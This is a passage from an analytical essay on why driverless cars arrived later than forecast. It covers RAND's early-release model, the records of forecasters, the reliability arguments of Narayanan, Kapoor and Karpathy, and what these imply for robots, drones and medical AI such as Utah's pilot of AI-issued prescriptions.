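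The FDA can also grant a drug accelerated approval based on an early sign of benefit, such as a shrinking tumor, and require a further trial after the drug goes on sale. Drugs on this route finish clinical development about three years sooner, according to *Valuation of Medical Innovation in Orphan Diseases*. Other fast-track programs seem to save less time. In *Clinical development and marketing application review times for novel orphan-designated drugs*, recent rare-disease drugs took a median of 7.2 years to reach a marketing application with these programs and 8.2 years without them. Regulators choose promising drugs for these routes, so the routes may account for only part of the time saved.

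### RAND's estimate of the cost of waiting

In 2017 Nidhi Kalra, who co-wrote RAND's study of test mileage, and David Groves applied the late-release argument to cars. *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* (Kalra and Groves, 2017) describes a model that compares yearly road deaths in a future with automated cars and one without them. Users supply the assumptions, which the model doesn't predict: how travel grows, how the safety of ordinary cars changes, when automated cars arrive and how fast they spread, whether they lead people to travel more, how safe they are at first and later, and whether owners can upgrade older ones.

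*The Enemy of Good*, by Kalra and Groves, compares releasing cars when they are 10 percent safer than the average driver with waiting until they are 75 or 90 percent safer. Across 500 scenarios, waiting never led to fewer deaths over the long term, and in some it led to more than half a million additional deaths. Over the shorter term, early release saved more lives in nearly all scenarios.

RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) compares two scenarios. In the first, the cars go on sale in 2020, when they are 10 percent safer than the average driver. They become 90 percent safer by 2035, cover 80 percent of US miles after 40 years and save 1.1 million lives by 2070. In the second, the cars go on sale in 2040, when they are already nearly perfect. People adopt them faster, so they cover 80 percent of miles after 30 years, but they save 580,000 lives by 2070.

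A much simpler calculation nearly reproduces both figures. If D is the number of people who would die on the roads in a year without automated cars, s the share of miles those cars drive, and a the fraction by which they are safer, then

lives saved in a year = D × s × a

Let s and a rise in straight lines between RAND's dates, and keep s at 80 percent once it gets there. With D set at a constant 53,000, the totals are 1.11 million and 572,000. That D is simply the value that fits best, but a single value fits both scenarios. Changing the other assumptions then shows which ones matter:

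| Assumption | Lives saved by 2070 |
|---|---|
| Release in 2020 at 10% safer, reaching 90% by 2035 | 1.11 million |
| Release in 2040 at 90% safer | 572,000 |
| Release in 2035 at 90% safer, after improving in tests alone | 763,000 |
| Release in 2020 at 10% safer, with no later improvement | 127,000 |
| Release in 2020 at 50% more dangerous than drivers, reaching 90% safer by 2035 | 1.09 million |

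About 7 percent of the lives saved under early release come before 2035. Most of the benefit comes from the head start in adoption, so early release would still save more lives even if cars could improve just as fast in testing. Improvement in the cars matters even more, because releasing cars early that never improve saves far fewer lives than waiting 20 years for good cars.

The last row is the most troubling. Cars that start out much worse than human drivers would kill about 2,500 more people in their first five years or so, yet the total for 2070 hardly changes. Kalra and Groves didn't recommend releasing such cars. But a policy based only on total lives over 50 years would allow them, so ruling them out requires some other principle.

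### Objections to early release

The people who bear the early risk may not be the ones who benefit later. Patients in a drug trial agree to take part, and many are ill enough to gain from a drug that works, but Elaine Herzberg had not agreed to Uber's tests. *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles* (2020) reports the philosopher Patrick Lin's argument that a fall in total deaths could still be wrong if one group, such as cyclists, died more often. Waymo's record so far doesn't show that pattern, since its cars injure far fewer cyclists and pedestrians per mile than human drivers do. The objection remains strong for a company with no comparable record.

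Kalra and Groves also assumed that the people releasing the car know how safe it is. Koopman and Wagner (2020), in *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*, pointed out that developers are least sure of this. They imagined a company with 100 million miles of recorded road data. An event that happens once every 100 million miles on average has a 37 percent chance of being absent from those data. There may be many such events, and together they could be common enough for a car that looked 10 percent safer than a human driver at release to be more dangerous.

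Koopman and Wagner still accept release before conclusive proof, on strict conditions. The company must do as much testing as is feasible, follow sound engineering practice, and investigate near misses without waiting for deaths. They also warn against launching a poor product and counting on later updates to fix it. Accelerated approval for drugs works similarly, but no agency has required follow-up evidence from robotaxi companies in the same way.

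The evidence is mixed on whether Waymo has learned from releasing its cars. Driving in public revealed faults with school buses, floods and construction zones that earlier tests had missed. But Waymo's advantage over human drivers in injury crashes did not grow during the first half of 2026, despite the extra miles. Its cars may have little left to gain, since other drivers cause many of the remaining crashes, and entering new cities may have hidden some progress. Either way, safety doesn't rise automatically with mileage, contrary to the assumption behind the straight lines in the calculation.

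Kalra herself warned that a backlash against one crash "could grind the industry to a halt". The study concludes, in passages quoted in Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives* (2017), that a middle ground between 10 percent and near-perfection may save the most lives, although its own long-term results favored 10 percent in every scenario. The difference comes from a judgment about how the public would react, which Kalra and Groves did not model.

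So far the worst self-driving accidents have stopped individual companies, Uber and Cruise, rather than the whole industry. Thalidomide had a wider effect because the law that followed applied to every new drug. Whether one disaster slows a whole industry probably depends on whether officials blame a company or the rules.

RAND disclosed that during the research Kalra's husband was co-founder and president of Nuro, a driverless-vehicle company, and had earlier worked on Google's self-driving project. It said he had no influence on the report. Readers can easily check the arithmetic, so the connection matters mainly for the choice of assumptions.

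### Which parts of the delay they share

The least accurate assumption has been the speed of adoption. In the straight-line version of RAND's first scenario, automated cars would be driving 12 percent of US miles by 2026. Waymo's share in late November was about 0.01 percent. New products usually spread slowly at first, but even a tenth of the projected share would be more than a hundred times Waymo's. Allowing the cars earlier would have changed little, because a fleet this small can prevent only a handful of deaths a year.

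Most of the delay in bringing out a new drug comes before approval, and after that a factory can often supply a whole country within months. A robotaxi company, by contrast, still has to buy a car for every few dozen daily rides and open a depot in every city.

Driverless car development most resembled drug development in the three years between Waymo's first driverless tests in the Phoenix area and its opening to the public. Like a drug company, Waymo exposed more people to risk in stages while it looked for rare harm, and it earned almost nothing from the product in the meantime. It may have taken three years, where drugs take nine or ten, because it didn't have to wait for a slow disease to progress and could fix its software between stages. The decade before 2015 was more like laboratory research, since engineers were still trying to build a car that could make the trip at all.

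## What the delay says about other kinds of AI

Between 2015 and 2019, the leaders of several companies predicted when driverless cars would arrive. Every date in the table below passed without the promised result, and people now cite these missed dates as a reason to doubt forecasts about AI in general.

| Forecaster | Date | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chris Urmson, Google | March 2015 | His son, then 11, will not need a driver's license in four and a half years | No driverless service open to the public by the end of 2019 |
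| Mark Fields, Ford | August 2016 | Ford will have a Level 4 car with no steering wheel in a commercial ride service in 2021 | Ford stopped funding its self-driving partner in 2022 |
| John Zimmer, Lyft | September 2016 | Self-driving cars will provide most Lyft rides within five years | Lyft sold its self-driving unit in April 2021 |
| Elon Musk, Tesla | October 2016 | A Tesla will drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017 | No such drive by then |
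| General Motors | November 2017 | Cruise will launch at scale in dense cities in 2019 | First paid driverless rides in June 2022, at night, in parts of San Francisco |
| Waymo | March 2018 | Up to 20,000 Jaguars, built in two years, could provide a million trips a day | About 71,000 paid rides a day in March 2026 |
| Elon Musk, Tesla | April 2019 | More than a million Tesla robotaxis will be on the road in 2020 | First paid driverless rides in January 2026 |

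Forecasts of how large robotaxi services would become were much further off than forecasts of when the first would start. Cruise charged its first driverless fares two and a half years after GM's deadline. In March 2026, Waymo was providing a fourteenth of the trips it had mentioned in 2018, with about a seventh of the cars and half as many trips per car.

A longer list gives the same result. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who co-founded the maker of the Roomba vacuum cleaner, reviewed 20 predictions by car and technology executives. He found that eighteen had come due and none had come true.

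Some people inside the industry made better forecasts. In a talk in early 2016, a year after the remark about his son, Urmson warned that self-driving cars might take as long as 30 years and that the first commercial versions might be limited to certain places and weather. In IEEE Spectrum's *The Masterminds Behind Toyota's Self-Driving Cars*, Gill Pratt, who ran Toyota's research institute, likewise expected Level 4 cars to reach cities with limits on area, weather and speed. Both described the kind of limited operating area that Waymo later used. By 2018 the heads of Waymo, GM, Ford and Aurora were also lowering expectations in public, according to Scientific American.

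### The skeptics' record

Brooks published his own dated predictions on 1 January 2018 and has scored them every year since. The results here combine his comments with what had happened by late 2026.

| Brooks's prediction | Date | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis in a major US city, with fixed pickup points and limits on weather and hours | Not before 2021 | Held, unless the Phoenix suburbs (October 2020) count as a major city |
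| Driverless taxis that pick up and drop off anywhere within a limited area | Not before 2032 | San Francisco had a service much like this in 2024, about eight years early |
| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | Not before 2028 | Almost certain to hold, with Waymo in 13 areas |
| A major city bans human drivers from a sizable area | 2027 to 2031 | No city was planning one, so probably too optimistic |

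"Not before" predictions are safer than the executives' forecasts because they fail only if something happens too soon. If driverless taxis had never arrived, Brooks would have scored perfectly on the first three rows. His miss on the second row is therefore significant, because it means the event came earlier than he predicted.

Brooks plays down that miss because remote staff help Waymo's cars. He wrote that companies don't disclose how often this happens but that it is "believed to be every few miles". California's data for the third quarter of 2026 point to a much lower rate, about one request per 106 miles with a passenger. But requests can surge above the average. During a San Francisco power cut on 20 December 2025, Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals, and some asked staff to confirm it was safe to go. The staff could not keep up, and waiting cars blocked intersections.

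Other skeptics claimed too early that they had been proved right. *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* (Los Angeles Times, 2024) called skeptics "ultimately validated" because authorities had ordered robotaxis off the streets. But California had suspended only Cruise, and Waymo's paid rides grew tenfold in the two years after May 2024. Marcus's *Face It, Self-Driving Cars Still Haven’t Earned Their Stripes* blamed the delay on rare situations, an explanation that has held up better.

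### Why reliability might slow AI everywhere

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes the best-known argument that AI will spread slowly. It divides the process into four stages: inventing AI methods, making products, early use by individuals, and the slower changes that organizations and laws must make. Better AI speeds up the early stages but doesn't remove the limits on the later ones. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor say their framework predicts slow effects "even if capabilities continue to advance rapidly".

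One obstacle is called the capability-reliability gap, the difference between what a system can do and what it does dependably. Narayanan says in a slide presentation that an AI can pass the bar exam, but lawyers don't spend their days answering exam questions.

Self-driving cars are one of the essay's main examples. Developers need road trials to find failures, but they can't expand the trials until the cars are safe enough, so each round of learning has to wait for a round of deployment. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, an analysis of the essay, also gives this need for field data as a major reason for the delay. Waymo's construction-zone failures fit the argument, since they came to light only after its cars were driving on freeways with no one at the wheel.

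Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, reached a similar view from experience. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in October 2025 that a friend had given him a flawless ride in one of Google's cars around 2014, and he had thought the technology was close. Karpathy now puts little weight on demonstrations. A system that works 90 percent of the time has its first "nine", one that works 99 percent of the time has two, and in his view each further nine takes about the same amount of work. If F is the failure rate and c is the work per nine, then

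work ≈ c × log₁₀(1/F)

Human drivers kill about one person per 92 million miles, so a car that matches them needs about eight nines of reliability per mile. Karpathy guessed that his team added two or three nines in five years, or one every 20 to 30 months. At that pace, eight nines would take 13 to 20 years. That range includes the fifteen years between the desert race and the Phoenix service, but the match is partly luck, because Karpathy was guessing and the number of nines depends on whether one counts per mile or per trip.

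The rule is also optimistic about rare situations, because in the imaginary fleet described earlier, making new kinds of events ten times rarer required a hundred times as many miles. Each nine can still take the same amount of time if the fleet grows exponentially. Waymo's rider-only total rose from 1 million miles in January 2023 to 271.3 million in June 2026, growing tenfold about every 17 months and a hundredfold in just under three years. For a company whose fleet grows more slowly, each nine would take longer than the last.

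### Inherited skills and cheap mistakes

Patel replied that much of the delay came from having to invent the AI. Engineers had to build software that could recognize objects and respond sensibly to something unfamiliar, such as a person waving traffic along, and today's general models already have some of that ability. He thinks putting AI to work in a new field may be more like taking a working self-driving car to a new city. Waymo opened in Tampa within 11 months of announcing its plans, so that comparison suggests a new field would take about a year rather than fifteen.

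The industry's history partly supports Patel. According to the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, when the driving-software company Wayve started in 2017, most of its rivals used huge hand-written programs that tried to cover every rare case. Wayve instead trained a single neural network, and much of the industry has since moved that way. Later robotaxi companies needed only two to four years less than Waymo, but they are a poor test of his view because they all started by 2017, before large general models existed. Karpathy doubted how much the new models give "for free", because they still have many gaps.

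Errors in digital work often do less harm than errors in driving. Narayanan found AI research tools more useful than AI shopping agents because a mistake in a report does less damage than a bad purchase. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a conversation with Cotra, he said that AI that carries skills over from games to open-ended tasks would count against his view, as would truly convincing simulations. He also said he would find it "super convincing" if a small team built an agent reliable enough to plan a wedding, even if it was too slow and expensive to sell.

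Karpathy pointed out that a mistake in production software can expose the personal data of millions of people, and that general programming involves a far wider range of tasks than driving. Patel noted that human drivers make a serious mistake about once every seven years. A coding agent with the same error rate per unit of work would make one much sooner because it works much faster. But programmers can test and review changes before release and restore an earlier version, while nobody can undo a collision. Copying a model also costs far less than building another car, and Karpathy agreed that digital products can spread much faster than physical ones.

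### Forecasts of AI that were too slow

Recent forecasts of general AI have underestimated progress, whereas forecasts of self-driving cars overestimated it. Todd (2026) scored 18 months of general AI forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters, who have strong records in predicting world events, expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in combined annualized revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion by July. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate was that AI would solve an open problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics around 2054. OpenAI published an AI solution to one of those problems in September 2026.

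Some forecasts of very fast AI progress did not come true. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that progress was at about 65 percent of the pace in their own aggressive scenario, and they raised the estimate to about 75 percent in July. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that median forecasts for 2025 were mostly close, and that the clearest miss underestimated progress.

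Company leaders were too optimistic about both self-driving cars and general AI, but by different amounts. Todd found that things AI leaders expected within six months usually took six to 18 months, or one to three times as long. GM's first paid driverless rides took about twice as long as it had forecast, and Tesla's took four times as long, although both services were tiny compared with what the companies had promised.

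Todd's results don't refute Narayanan and Kapoor. Most of the misses he records concern test scores and revenue, and he agrees that AI has not yet had large effects on economic output or employment. One of his measures is the longest task that AI completes 80 percent of the time, with length measured by how long the task takes a person. Most forecasters expected this to reach three hours by the end of 2026, and it did so in April. That is rapid progress, but a system that fails one time in five hasn't reached 90 percent reliability, the first nine. But people used AI for 5.7 percent of work tasks at the end of 2025, when most forecasters had expected 4 percent. So in office work, both AI's ability and its use have grown faster than expected.

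### Robots and drones

Warehouse robots spread without a long public delay. Kiva Systems, founded in 2003, had robots carrying shelves for retailers within five years. Amazon bought the company in 2012 and announced its millionth warehouse robot in 2025. These machines work in buildings that one company controls, often in areas closed to people, so a failure usually stops work without hurting anyone. Brooks's current company makes warehouse robots that work among people. He says they run without remote operators and any worker can grab one and redirect it.

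Delivery drones fly over people who never agreed to it, and they took longer. In December 2013, Amazon's then head, Jeff Bezos, said drone delivery might be four or five years away. Amazon made its first deliveries to US customers nine years later, in December 2022. Wing, which like Waymo belongs to Alphabet, tested deliveries in Australia in 2014 and opened a public service in Virginia in October 2019. Zipline was delivering blood to hospitals in Rwanda by October 2016. Its drones flew over thinly populated country and carried supplies that could save lives, and the government supported the service.

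For household robots, the delay between demonstration and product may not have started yet. Robot vacuum cleaners have been on sale since 2002, and the company Brooks co-founded has sold 55 million cleaning robots, but these are too light and slow to hurt anyone badly. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, Brooks (2026) wrote that he knew of no laboratory demonstration of a robot that could get around almost any American home, and that he had not seen a dependable demonstration of one that could help an old person out of bed. He has a stake as the founder of a rival kind of robot company, and AI is moving fast enough that his judgment could soon be out of date. If he is right, developers of such robots are still where car researchers were before the desert races, and they will face a further wait for reliability after the first demonstrations.

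### Medical AI and Utah's prescriptions

In April 2018 the FDA authorized IDx-DR, a system that checks photographs of the eye for damage from diabetes without a doctor interpreting them. Its maker had tested it on 900 patients at ten clinics in 2017. About a quarter of the patients had the eye disease, so the trial quickly produced enough cases to show how often the system missed it. Fatal crashes are too rare for a test fleet of self-driving cars to gather evidence that quickly.

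Other medical AI has done worse in practice than on paper. According to Prospect, Narayanan and Kapoor found that tools for predicting conditions such as sepsis often failed in hospitals. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marks this as a miss, labeled "Radiologists obsolete". The label goes further than his prediction, which was about skill in reading scans, but his advice was wrong because hospitals still need radiologists.

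On 5 October 2026 Utah began a staged pilot that lets an AI from the company Nolla Health issue new acne prescriptions, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026). A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients and reviews decisions after the fact up to the 500th patient. After that, a physician checks a weekly sample. The AI can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin, much as a robotaxi can drive only within its operating area.

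The stages depend on the number of patients, so how long they last depends on demand:

| New patients a day | Days to the 100th patient | Days to the 500th patient |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 500 |
| 5 | 20 | 100 |
| 20 | 5 | 25 |

Unless demand is very low, close supervision will last months at most, whereas Waymo took three years in Phoenix to go from removing the driver to opening to the public. But even 500 patients without a serious error are weak evidence about rare harm. By the zero-failure formula, 100 such patients rule out only rates above about one in 33, and 500 rule out only rates above about one in 167. The short schedule is reasonable mainly because most harm from a skin cream is mild and stops when the patient stops using it. Using the same thresholds for blood thinners or insulin would be reckless, since a wrong dose can kill.

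### What one case can support

Four features would predict a long lag: severe harm, failures too rare to count quickly, irreversible damage, and risk to bystanders who didn't consent.

| System | Worst likely harm | How often testers see the event that matters | Reversible? | Bystanders at risk? | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robotaxi (Waymo) | Death | Very rarely | No | Yes | 5 years from first driverless public trip to open service |
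| Delivery drone (Wing) | Serious injury or death | Very rarely | No | Yes | 5 years from test deliveries to US public service |
| Eye exam (IDx-DR) | Loss of sight | In about a quarter of patients | Partly, at the next exam | No | About a year from trial to authorization |
| Acne prescription (Utah) | Usually irritation | Unknown | Mostly | No | Probably months from first patient to sampled review |

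The four cases fit the pattern, but they can't show which feature matters most. The robotaxi and the drone share all four features, and both also need costly machines and public permission. Self-driving cars are also a biased example because people cite them for being late, and someone who started with chatbots would reach the opposite conclusion.

Rarity is the easiest feature to turn into a forecast. If a fleet performs u tasks a day, then ruling out a failure rate above F takes about

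days ≈ 3 / (F × u)

Suppose 100 care robots each lift a person out of bed ten times a day. After 30 days without dropping anyone, they could rule out a drop rate above one per 10,000 lifts. Ruling out a death rate above one per million lifts would take 3,000 days without a death, or about eight years. A fleet ten times as large would need ten months, but the fleet can't safely grow that large until someone has evidence that the robots are safe. Robotaxi companies faced the same problem.

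The formula assumes that someone insists on the evidence. Ajeya Cotra, who studies AI risk, objected in the conversation with Narayanan that slow adoption by the most cautious users reveals little about where the first serious consequences will appear. Regulation and customers' caution slow helpful uses, but criminals don't need a safety case. She also worried that AI companies might use their systems mainly for their own research, where outsiders would see little until the effects were large. The delays measured for cars all come from companies that needed the public as passengers.
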